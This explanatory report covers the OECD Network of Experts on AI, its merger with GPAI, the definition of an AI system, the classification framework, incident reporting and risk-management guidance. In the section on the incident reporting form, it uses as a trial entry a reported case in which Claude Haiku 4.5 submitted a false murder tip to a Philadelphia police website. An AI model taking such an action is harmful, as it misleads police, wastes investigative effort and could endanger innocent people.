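# The OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI) and its working groups

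## How the network works and how its advice becomes OECD policy

The OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI) is an informal network of unpaid specialists who advise the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on artificial intelligence. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris through which 38 countries, most of them rich democracies, compare policies and agree common standards. The network's experts work for ministries, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society groups. Governments make the decisions, so the experts' influence depends on how much of their advice OECD staff and national delegates keep.

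Most of the network's work builds on the OECD AI Principles, formally the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Five further recommendations advise governments on research funding, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international co-operation. An OECD Recommendation has no legal force, but countries that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. By the 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had adhered to this one.

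The OECD publishes this work on its OECD.AI Policy Observatory website, along with data on AI trends and a database of national policies. By January 2024 the database covered 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, according to the OECD (2024) report to ministers on how countries were implementing the Principles. The Observatory also hosts the AI Wonk blog, where AI experts write about current issues for a wider public. Its posts carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the OECD or its members.

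### From a temporary group to a merged community

ONE AI grew out of an earlier expert group whose only task was to work out what a set of AI principles should contain. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee, which consists of national delegates, agreed to convene that group in May 2018. More than 50 people met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 under Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister. The OECD's list of participants includes Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, Barry O'Brien of IBM, Verity Harding of DeepMind and Jack Clark of OpenAI, as well as Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Anna Byhovskaya of the OECD's trade union committee. Delegates then turned the group's final document into a draft Recommendation, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019.

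The committee judged the method a success and decided in July 2019 to create a standing network. The network first met in early 2020, and the committee has renewed its mandate every year since. One early group dealt with national AI policies and produced a review of them in 2021. Others worked on classifying AI systems and on tools for trustworthy AI, and a task force on computing capacity followed.

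In early 2022 the committee promoted the national-policies group to an official OECD body, the Working Party on AI Governance. Its members are mostly the civil servants in charge of AI policy at home. The change gave the remaining expert groups a formal audience: Wyckoff (2022), in *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI*, showed one working party with three expert bodies supporting it. (The Working Party goes by the acronym AIGO, which had also been the 2018 expert group's, and older documents are confusing for that reason.)

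By spring 2024 the network had over 400 experts in six groups. The groups covered risk and accountability, AI incidents, computing capacity and climate, AI futures, an index for measuring trustworthy AI, and the overlap between AI and data protection.

Within months, the OECD's AI work merged with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which fifteen founding members including the EU had launched in 2020. GPAI had its own experts and working groups, but the OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that was due to expire in December 2023. Talks on a replacement failed, and members extended the arrangement by six months. A small working group then proposed either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or combining GPAI with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the combination in March 2024. The practical reasons, according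 to the concept note that GPAI (2024) prepared for its ministers, were that two overlapping secretariats would become one and the annual fee for countries outside the OECD budget would fall from €54,000 to €20,000.

Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary that strongly favours the merger, traces GPAI's deeper troubles to its design. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the substantive work, which left other member countries with little sense of ownership, and governments found it almost impossible to pay another government's centre. Experts had also joined expecting to help make policy, but the United States and some large European countries wanted them to build practical tools and leave policy to officials. According to the commentary, the OECD, with technical input from ONE AI, produced the usable material that GPAI did not.

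The merger combined the two networks' experts into one community, which now has over 500 members. GPAI's members would nominate experts on a rolling basis, and the concept note proposed no limit on how long anyone could take part. The working groups' co-chairs gained seats on the Steering Group, which prepares business for governments, and observer status in the Plenary, where governments make the decisions. The two networks' topics have been slower to merge. In 2025, the OECD's community page still listed all six ONE AI topics alongside GPAI's four old ones, with "AI, Data & Privacy" and "Data Governance" as separate entries.

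GPAI now has 46 member countries plus the EU, after Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. The members' ministers met in New Delhi that month and called the integrated partnership a success, according to GPAI (2026), though they were judging their own decision.

### Who takes part, and on what terms

The OECD set out the rules for experts in terms of reference issued in July 2024, just as the merger began. Each member country and each of four recognised stakeholder bodies, which represent business, trade unions, civil society and the internet technical community, may nominate up to two experts per group. The group's co-chairs decide whether to invite a nominee. The Secretariat, the OECD staff who run the groups, can add people where a discipline, region or interest is missing.

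Experts serve one-year terms, after which the co-chairs decide whether to renew each of them based on attendance, contribution and the group's needs. The OECD pays no fees and covers travel only in unusual cases. It asks experts for about two and a half hours a month, made up of a 90-minute online meeting and an hour of preparatory calls, though in practice the meetings take place every six to eight weeks. In that time experts can correct a draft and point to evidence, but few will write a long report.

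Each group has at least two co-chairs, who put in three to five hours a month. The Secretariat proposes them in consultation with member countries. The co-chairs steer the agenda, moderate meetings and present results to delegates. They are meant to have different backgrounds, as in the AI futures group. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) lists that group's first co-chairs as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads AI ethics at IBM; and Michael Schönstein, who had represented Germany's labour ministry on the 2018 expert group. Feedback from delegates to the Working Party shaped the futures group's aims before its experts first met.

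Co-chairs aim for full consensus, which exists when nobody speaks against a text at the last meeting or through official channels. Failing that, they can accept rough consensus, which requires the agreement of at least half the participants plus one. The terms of reference call this a "broad majority", although a group could send forward a text that nearly half its members opposed. If there is no rough consensus either, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, provided it describes the disagreement neutrally.

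### From outline to publication

Under the rules of the merged partnership, a report passes through these steps:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts, in line with a work programme that governments have approved.
2. The Steering Group comments. It includes interested governments, stakeholder bodies, the expert centres and the working groups' co-chairs, and it takes no decisions.
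3. The Plenary, in which every member country has an equal place, comments on the revised outline.
4. The Secretariat writes the full document in consultation with the experts.
5. The Plenary asks for changes, or approves the document and declassifies it, which means that it releases the text to the public. It decides by consensus.
6. The OECD publishes the report with both logos.

Business, unions, civil society and the expert co-chairs can speak in the Plenary but have no part in the decision. Before the merger, the process was similar, but the Working Party and the Digital Policy Committee filled the Plenary's role. Governments have therefore had the final say both before and after the merger. The Secretariat also has influence, because its staff propose the co-chairs, prepare the agendas, keep the records and write the drafts. Experts' points mostly reach delegates in words that an official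 has chosen.

Experts can also work outside this procedure, on applied projects that the three GPAI centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo run with national funding under a separate label, "GPAI Associated Project". The concept note gave member governments three weeks to comment on each proposal. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists nine projects for 2026, including a mentoring scheme for teams building responsible AI and a network of laboratories that study AI at work.

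A Recommendation goes through more steps than a report, because only the OECD Council can adopt or change one. The Council consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, and sometimes meets at the level of ministers. The Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the Digital Policy Committee approved the draft 2024 revision of the Principles on 4 April. Ministers adopted it on 3 May.

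### The definition of an AI system

The Principles' one-sentence definition of an AI system is the best test of what this work produces. A law on AI needs a definition to set its scope, and two countries with different definitions will regulate different things. The OECD wrote its definition in 2019 and changed it in November 2023. The EU then put a very similar version of the new definition into Article 3(1) of its AI Act. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) quotes the EU definition in full.

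| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | As OECD 2023 |
| Input | No mention | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | As OECD 2023 |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 |
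| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | As OECD **2019** |
| Adaptiveness | No mention | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | A system "may exhibit" it |

An AI Wonk post by the OECD explains each edit to the definition. The OECD dropped "human-defined" because nobody writes down all of a modern system's objectives. A chatbot acquires some of them by imitating human text and some from people's ratings of its answers. The clause on inference covers the role of input. An image classifier, for example, infers a label by passing pixels through a network. Adding "content" makes clear that the Principles cover systems that generate text, images or video, although the post says content was technically already a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. "Physical" replaced "real" because virtual environments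 are also real for the systems that act in them. Adaptiveness covers systems that keep changing while in use, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its owner.

The OECD dropped "operate with varying levels" from its wording on autonomy because a reader might think it described a single system whose autonomy rises and falls. The phrase was meant to convey that systems differ from one another in autonomy. The EU kept the phrase and applied it to each individual system, so the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as a separate element of the legal test. The OECD and EU texts share most of their words, but lawyers might contest this difference.

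The OECD and the EU both wanted their definitions of AI to match. The OECD post gives alignment with the EU and Japan as a strategic reason for making the change when it did. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act says the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, without naming any. The OECD's report to ministers lists the Council of Europe's AI convention as another text that adopted the new wording.

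The 2019 definition owes a good deal to outside experts, but their work predates ONE AI. Marko Grobelnik of the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia and Javier Juárez Mojica of Mexico's telecommunications regulator moderated the 2018 group's subgroup on the definition, named "What is AI". The OECD's own accounts credit member countries with the 2023 change and describe no role for ONE AI in the wording. Delegates to the committee and the Working Party approved the draft in a joint session on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it three weeks later. Brookings lists an AI definition among the things the OECD produced with ONE AI's input, but does not say which version or what the input was. Individual experts may well have commented on the 2023 text, and some were also delegates, but no phrase in it can be traced to the network on this evidence.

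The wider revision of May 2024 is better documented. It added or strengthened passages on misinformation, misuse, environmental sustainability and the ability to override or shut down a system that causes harm, and it moved risk management under accountability. The Working Party prepared it, drawing on its surveys of national policy and on a questionnaire to its own delegates, which received seventeen answers on the opportunities of generative AI and seven on its risks. The network's clearest influence on the Principles is in how they describe an AI system's lifecycle. The 2019 text described it in two tiers of stages. ONE AI's classification framework, the OECD's later work on risk and the US standards agency NIST had all used a simpler, single sequence running from planning to operation. The report to ministers cited that practice as grounds for simplifying the official definition, and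 the 2024 text uses the single sequence.

### Assessments and criticisms

Few people have studied the network itself, and none of the works cited here isolates what its experts contributed. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda for the field, called work on global AI governance "still in its infancy". Existing work mostly concerns the OECD Principles, which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) ranks as the foremost multilateral principles on AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) traces their influence in the EU, Japan, Canada and Latin America, but it was written for GPAI's Montreal centre with money from Google's philanthropic arm. The OECD's own report finds the Principles in the national strategies of Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye.

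Critics object that the network's output is not binding. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* responds that governments can adapt a non-binding text to their own circumstances at their own pace. K4D's *Shaping the Future of AI* adds that such arrangements tend to include business and civil society alongside states. The OECD's definition of AI supports the OECD's argument, since the definition became binding once the EU legislated. But in the 2024 review, governments that adhere to the Principles said their main difficulty was turning such general statements into practical measures, and several thought the Principles would not contain AI's risks without regulation.

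Membership is an older complaint. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued that the OECD's initiative would have to represent the whole international community, not only OECD countries, to become the undisputed centre of AI policymaking. Brookings responded in 2024 that the merged body was diverse enough to avoid this criticism and small enough to be effective. That is only partly convincing. India, Brazil, Argentina, Serbia and Senegal now sit as equals with OECD members, which is a real change, but the membership list in the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* includes only one African country, Senegal, and does not include China. Brookings reports that the United States joined GPAI partly to build a coalition that would isolate China, so China is unlikely to join through gradual enlargement.

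The sharpest criticism comes from McNeil's *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance*, a set of slides from doctoral research at McMaster University in Canada. McNeil argues that large technology firms steer the agenda through OECD expert groups, the AI futures work and the AI Wonk blog, and that the result is a market-friendly model of governance opposed to hard law. The slides identify these channels but do not trace any clause of an OECD text to a company. Of the 55 members on the 2018 membership list, 33 sat for governments or the European Commission, four represented business, two the trade unions and two the civil society council. About five of the thirteen invited experts worked for companies or AI laboratories. Together, the business representatives and company experts were a minority, but they outnumbered the union representatives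 by more than four to one. These counts reveal little about who supplied the arguments.

Better evidence would have to come from the meetings, which are closed. The AI futures group meets under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Under the terms of reference, experts in any group may not pass on internal drafts. Only OECD staff can consult the recordings. The OECD does publish summaries of the futures group's meetings, without names. Confidentiality probably makes officials and company employees more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether IBM, a trade union or a ministry changed a draft.

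## Classifying an AI system and reporting an AI incident

The definition of an AI system determines which software a rule can cover, but it includes both programs that score loan applicants and programs that play board games. Regulators who want to treat the two differently need a way to describe how they differ. ONE AI's classification framework, which the OECD (2022) published in February 2022, was an early attempt to provide this. It consists of 37 criteria, each with a question about the system. More than 60 experts worked on it from February 2020. Their co-chairs were Marko Grobelnik and Jack Clark, both from the 2018 expert group, and Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

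A completed classification describes a system but does not score its risk or cover what the operator does to reduce that risk. The OECD intended the framework as a basis for public registers of algorithms, more detailed criteria for particular sectors, and incident reports. When the framework came out, the UK's medicines regulator and its institute for assessing treatments were already adapting it to sort AI products for assessment.

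### The five dimensions and a worked example

| Dimension | Criteria | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | 6 | Users, people affected, ability to opt out, effects on rights, well-being and jobs |
| Economic Context | 6 | Sector, business function and model, importance to essential services, scale, maturity |
| Data & Input | 9 | Collection, origin, ownership, personal data, structure, size and quality |
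| AI Model | 11 | Rules or learning, ownership, changes during use, how far users can understand the output |
| Task & Output | 5 | Task, autonomy, application area, methods of evaluation |

The first two dimensions apply only to systems in use, while the other three also apply to systems still in development. The OECD marked thirteen criteria, mostly technical, as questions to answer only where objective and consistent information exists.

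SCORE is a deployed credit-scoring system that both the OECD and CSET used as an example, though its name may have been changed. It combines a set of rules with applicants' payment histories, and a person reviews the resulting score before granting or refusing a loan. Twenty-six people classified SCORE in a public consultation in June 2021. The table shows some of the OECD's own answers alongside the level of agreement among those respondents.

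| Criterion | OECD's answer | Agreement among respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Amateur (bank employee) | High |
| Ability to opt out | None | High |
| Personal data | Identifies the applicant | High |
| Type of model | Hybrid of rules and statistics | Medium |
| Essential services depend on it | Yes | Low |
| How the model learned | From data, plus human-encoded knowledge | Low |
| Data quality | Unknown, but data appropriate | Low |
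| Autonomy | Low | Low |

High agreement means that over 75% of respondents chose the same answer when there were two options, or over 65% when there were three, whether or not that answer matched the OECD's.

A loan applicant can say who uses the scoring system, whom it affects and whether applicants can avoid it, but only the bank or its supplier can say how large and how good the data are, or how the model learned from them. Even the OECD's experts wrote "quality unknown" for the data, and "context-dependent" on whether users have the information to understand the score.

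Experts also disagreed about SCORE. The OECD's report rates its autonomy as low, meaning that the system acts only if a human agrees. OECD (2022) slides from the same month rate credit scoring as medium, meaning that it acts unless a human objects. The report treats the system as critical to essential services, but the experts who supplied CSET's reference answers did not. Some of the report's answers look like simple mistakes. For example, it classifies credit scoring under human language technologies, although its own description of "automation and/or optimisation" includes forecasting and fits much better.

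### How well people could use the drafts

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) describes a test that CSET ran in September and December 2020. CSET recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned each person to one of several frameworks. Each person classified three to five systems from short descriptions, for a total of 1,831 classifications. Frameworks A, B and C had only two dimensions, autonomy and impact, and differed mainly in how they defined and labelled autonomy. Framework D was an early OECD draft with four dimensions (context, input, model and output) and nine criteria.

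CSET did not randomise participants between A and the other three. Everyone in the September round used A, half of them without a summary sheet, and CSET divided the December group among B, C and D. Any comparison with A therefore also compares two groups recruited three months apart.

CSET counted a system's trait as consistently classified when at least 65% of users gave the same answer. By that standard, users of framework D classified 51% of traits consistently and users of C 44%, while A and B scored lower than C. According to the OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, the rate of consistent and correct answers for C and D was more than double that for A without the summary sheet. D's lead came from criteria that the other frameworks lacked. On autonomy and impact alone, D scored 43%, level with C. On the five systems common to all the frameworks, C scored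 highest, with 60%.

Users judged a system's context better than its technical traits. Most of D's users agreed on the sector, impact and importance of most systems. They agreed on the structure of the data for only two of the seven systems, and on how the model had learned for only one, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. They agreed on autonomy for only one system, a program that predicts drug interactions, and 76% rated it "medium" where the experts had chosen "low". Eleven US government staff who tried the two-dimension frameworks, a very small sample, were also less consistent on autonomy (29% of ratings) than on impact (57%).

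CSET was not a neutral tester, since Murdick co-chaired the group that wrote the draft and Aiken contributed to it. But its results were unfavorable to the draft, with about half the traits falling short.

CSET's working notes for the OECD (2021), dated 11 January 2021, suggest that the draft was also tiring to use. Of all unfinished responses, 48% came from people who gave up after reading the OECD draft or during a first classification, against 10% for the other frameworks. These preliminary figures are shares of the unfinished responses, not drop-out rates, and only 38 people had completed the OECD version by then. The notes also listed autonomy among the traits that users classified well, but the full results did not support this.

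The draft then changed a good deal. In June 2021, an OECD (2021) presentation still showed four dimensions and 20 core criteria. In its consultation document, the OECD (2021) invited views on whether to separate core criteria from optional ones and whether people could apply the core ones reliably. It received more than 850 survey responses, but only 151 contained a complete classification of one of the seven example systems. Respondents again did better on people and economic context than on technology.

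The final version has a separate dimension for people and the planet, several reworded questions and the marks on thirteen criteria. The OECD said it added the marks because answers were inconsistent, but it did not apply them evenly. It left autonomy unmarked, although average agreement on it was 56%, and marked the question of whether a model is generative, which had 80% agreement. It may have marked that question because 31% of respondents were unsure or left it blank. The OECD also kept graded labels for autonomy, with descriptions such as "human-in-the-loop", although CSET had found that people did better with "action", "decision" and "perception". Neither CSET's test nor the consultation covered the final wording.

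### Incidents, hazards and the reporting form

The classification framework became one of the building blocks for a standard incident report. ONE AI's expert group on AI incidents, set up in January 2023, first had to decide what to count. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) gives the resulting definitions, which aim for clarity "without being overly prescriptive". An AI incident is an event, or a series of them, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

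- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is an incident, while one running a red light on an empty street is a hazard.

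Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, explain how the Secretariat and the expert group built the form. They collected 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the classification framework, the OECD's portal on product recalls, the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and the independent AI Incident Database. Ten criteria appeared in at least three of the four sources and qualified automatically. The drafters then added nineteen they considered essential, such as who is submitting the report and how large the harm was. They cut technical detail the most, keeping four of the 25 candidate criteria on data and models. That fits the results of the classification tests, in which outsiders struggled with questions about data and models.

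Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, the link between the AI system and the event, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and its developer are all optional. Authorities that adopt the form can make more fields mandatory.

The selection method favours the OECD's vocabulary. Three of the four sources are OECD products, so a criterion had to appear in at least two of them to qualify automatically. A criterion found in all three could qualify even if it was missing from the AI Incident Database. The sources also overlap, because the OECD modelled AIM's categories on the classification framework. The answer lists for affected groups, business functions, scale, tasks and autonomy all come from that framework, and another field lists the OECD AI Principles.

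The bias probably affects the wording more than the coverage. The automatic criteria include the country, the sector and the people affected, which almost any incident form would contain. The nineteen additions did not depend on the count, and Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the independent database, was one of the contributors. The extra work falls mainly on an authority whose existing forms use other categories, since it would have to translate them.

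### A trial entry: the Philadelphia police tip

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). *Fortune* covered the case in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026). The entries below use the case to illustrate how the form would work and are not an official report.

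| Mandatory field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AI model sends false murder tip to Philadelphia police |
| Description | In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website. The tip ended up marked as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". |
| Link to the AI system | Direct cause; arguably also human error, through inadequate monitoring |
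| Submitter | Researcher with no tie to Anthropic or the police; contact details |
| Supporting material | Anthropic's report; *Fortune*'s article |
| Severity | Hazard or incident |
| Type of harm | Public interest/critical infrastructure |

Most of this is easy to fill in from public sources, but severity requires judgement. The argument for "hazard" is that the tip ended up as spam, so any harm stayed hypothetical. If detectives had believed it, they might have lost time on a murder case or questioned an innocent person, and either outcome could plausibly have met the definition of an incident.

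"Hazard" seems a better classification than "incident" for a false tip sent to the police. The tip could count as an incident because the form lists public safety and emergency services among its critical functions, the definition sets no minimum for disruption, and even a quickly discarded tip takes up some police attention. But on that reading, every piece of machine-written spam sent to a police force would be an incident. Submitters can avoid the choice by ticking more than one level of severity, though anyone compiling statistics from such reports would then have to choose for them.

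### How AIM turns news into counts

AIM leaves that choice to language models. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the procedure in use since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves the events tagged with AI topics.
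2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country, severity and type of harm. It works from three articles by different, highly ranked outlets.
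5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

AIM adds articles to an event for four days. Later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a long-running story such as a court case can inflate the count of events.

In one passage of its AIM methodology, the OECD reports that about 1,000 AI-related events a day yield around 10 incidents or hazards, but in another it gives an average of 30 a day. These rates amount to about 3,650 and 11,000 entries a year, and the OECD does not explain the difference on the page.

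Published accuracy figures cover only the older software. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports that 89% of the items the software flagged as incidents were real incidents, and that it found 90% of all the real ones. The test set had 245 incidents and 94 non-incidents, chosen to look similar, so these percentages imply about 27 false flags. The software was less accurate at describing the harm, with a combined accuracy score of 76% for severity and 57% for type. The OECD is relabelling the older entries with the new method, but its methodology page has no accuracy figures for the language models.

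AIM's counts are best read as a measure of press attention. They can quickly reveal a new kind of problem and show which topics are gaining or losing coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses them this way, sorting reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage. The counts cannot show how often AI causes harm, because a worker wrongly rejected by a hiring program may never find out, and a company that discovers a fault may keep it quiet. The older method's description also mentions only English articles, so harm in countries with little English-language coverage was easier to miss.

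The OECD's *AI Incidents* page says that incidents reported in the media are probably a small subset of the total, but also that the data show an exponential increase. Part of that increase could come from greater press interest in AI or from changes in how AIM detects events. Calculating a rate of harm would also require a denominator, such as the number of systems or decisions, which news reports do not provide.

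The AI Incident Database relies on people instead. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to include it and then add detail using published taxonomies. This process is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents classified under CSET's detailed taxonomy of harms, a number that AIM would log in one to three weeks. Both databases depend heavily on what becomes public, but the human-edited records are better for studying why systems fail, while AIM is more useful for spotting a sudden wave of deepfake scams.

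### Open submissions and official use

Reports from people with direct knowledge would fill some of these gaps. Perset and colleagues proposed opening AIM to submissions, which would also be the first practical test of the 29 criteria. In September 2025 the OECD was still developing the submission process. A year later its incidents page described AIM as tracking incidents "as reported in the press" and as "not the final product". AIM does not appear to take open submissions yet, although the page may be out of date.

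In 2025 Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test the form and wanted to see how it fits with the G7 questionnaire for AI developers, which also has questions on incidents. None of the OECD documents cited here names an authority that has adopted the form.

An authority that did so would still have to design most of the reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies choices that a form cannot settle, including who must report, above what threshold, how to enforce the duty and what happens afterwards. Another is whether to allow anonymous reports. The OECD's form requires information about the submitter, and its fields include an email address and an affiliation, which could deter employees from reporting their employer's system.

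## Managing AI risks and reporting on them publicly

ONE AI's expert group on risk and accountability works on how companies can find and fix faults before they lead to incidents. Companies already have many frameworks for this, from standards bodies, national agencies and the EU. The OECD was concerned that incompatible frameworks would make trustworthy AI "more complex and costly in practice", so it looked for a short procedure that would fit them all.

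### Define, assess, treat, govern

The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* (2023) sets out that procedure in four steps. Companies repeat the steps at each stage of a system's life and use the results of one step in the others. In the report's approach, everyone involved is accountable according to their role and ability to act, so the people responsible change from stage to stage. The first two columns below match stages to actors, following Caira's *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks* (2023). The third applies them to an invented tool that ranks job applications.

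| Stage | Main actors | A question about the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | System operators | Should software rank applicants for these jobs at all? |
| Collect and process data | Data collectors and processors | Do past hiring records contain biased decisions? |
| Build and validate the model | Developers and modellers | Does the ranking treat equally qualified groups alike? |
| Deploy | System integrators | Do recruiters see everyone, or only the top of the list? |
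| Operate and monitor | System operators | Have shortlisting rates changed since launch? |
| Use the system or feel its effects | End-users and other stakeholders | Can a rejected applicant ask for a human review? |

Suppose a software firm sells this tool to a supermarket chain. To define the task, the two companies agree on its scope, the people it affects, the OECD AI Principles that matter most and the criteria for judging risk. They might decide that the shortlisting rates for qualified men and women should differ by no more than two percentage points.

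Assessing the risk means finding out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much it would harm individuals, groups and society. In tests, the tool shortlists 60% of qualified men but 54% of qualified women, because it marks applicants down for career breaks. Across 10,000 qualified women a year, that six-point gap keeps 600 off the shortlist, though it may look minor for any one applicant. If rival chains buy the same tool, some of those women will lose out at every employer in town. The OECD report warns more generally that small risks can add up to a larger one.

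The companies then treat the risk in proportion to its likelihood and reach. The software firm removes career breaks from the ranking and repeats the test, while the chain has recruiters read a sample of the rejected applications. If the difference stays above two points, the chain stops using the tool to reject applicants.

Governing covers work that supports the other steps, such as monitoring, record-keeping, consultation and building a culture in which staff take risk seriously. The chain gives a named manager the power to suspend the tool, checks shortlisting rates every quarter and tells applicants that software ranks them. When the software firm updates the model, both companies assess it again. OECD slides from 2022 listed five steps, including monitoring, which the 2023 report moved under "govern".

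The procedure does not establish whether two percentage points is the right limit. A company could complete and document all four steps just as well with a limit of ten points. The steps require a company to state its criteria, which allows critics to challenge them, but the company must take those criteria from law or its own judgement.

### Comparing the risk frameworks

The OECD drew its four steps mainly from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the general risk standard ISO 31000, and its own due diligence guidance for companies. ONE AI's expert group was then to check how well other frameworks fitted these steps. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability* lists the group's leaders as Nozha Boujemaa of IKEA, Sebastian Hallensleben of the German technology association VDE, and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels. They planned to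 map each framework onto the four steps, compare its terms with those of the others, and turn the results into practical advice on due diligence. The frameworks came from ISO, NIST, the engineering association IEEE, the EU, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OECD itself.

The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023) concluded that all the frameworks it analysed follow a similar process. The same activities often have different names, as the glossary of the OECD's later due diligence guidance shows.

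| OECD, 2023 | NIST | ISO 31000 | OECD due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Map | Scope, context and criteria | Identify |
| Assess | Measure | Risk assessment | Assess |
| Treat | Manage | Risk treatment | Cease, prevent, mitigate |
| Govern | Govern, including monitoring | Monitoring and review as a separate step | Embed in policies, track, communicate |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers many of the same topics as the voluntary NIST and ISO texts, but it is legally binding. It requires providers of high-risk systems to identify, analyse and evaluate known and foreseeable risks. Caira found that most of the differences between frameworks concerned governance.

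The frameworks also define risk differently. The EU defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to public interests and fundamental rights that EU law protects. NIST and ISO include good consequences as well as bad ones. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, voluntary standards that governments promote to companies, cover harm to people, society and the environment rather than to the company itself. This includes harm that a company is connected to only through its suppliers or customers.

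These definitions can lead to different decisions. NIST allows a company to transfer or accept a risk, so the supermarket chain could count insurance against discrimination claims as a response. The insurance would not help the women the tool had rejected. Under the OECD's guidance, the chain would have to try to prevent the discrimination and help remedy any it had caused. The frameworks agree on four steps, but these are so general that almost any competent process would match them.

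### Due diligence guidance

Later OECD guidance builds on this comparison. In January 2026, the OECD's Digital Policy Committee and Investment Committee approved the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. According to its foreword (OECD, 2026), the guidance is based on work by the expert group on risk and accountability, which has more than 100 members. Two official working parties oversaw the project, and business, union and civil society bodies reviewed the text. The foreword does not show which passages the experts wrote, but it describes a larger role for them than the OECD's accounts of the 2023 change to the definition of AI do.

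The guidance has six steps. Companies should put responsible conduct into their policies, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, communicate what they have done and help provide a remedy. The OECD says the last step and the advice on consulting affected people fill gaps in other frameworks. Each step begins with a table of related provisions in other frameworks and laws. The table for the first step covers 18 of these, including South Korea's AI Basic Act and Singapore's AI Verify. The OECD warns that the provisions are related but not equivalent, so a company that satisfies one cannot assume it has satisfied the rest.

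How much a company must do depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it or is only linked to it through a business relationship. In one of the OECD's scenarios, a firm sells software that monitors workers to a company that has been fined for unlawful union-busting. The buyer uses it to identify and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because it designed the product without adequate safeguards and knew or could have known about the buyer's record. If a university obtains the same software for research but uses it to secretly monitor its own staff, the seller does not contribute, because it had no reason to foresee the misuse. By this reasoning, the firm behind the hiring tool would probably contribute to discrimination if it ignored its own test results, and would owe rejected applicants part of the remedy.

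OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, was disappointed that the final text "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI", though it found the guidance useful. The OECD chose not to tie the guidance to particular risks so that it would not go out of date. The guidance does list some uses that other frameworks consider high-risk, including CV-sorting and credit scoring. A large developer can identify the others itself, but a small company that buys one hiring tool would benefit from a fuller list.

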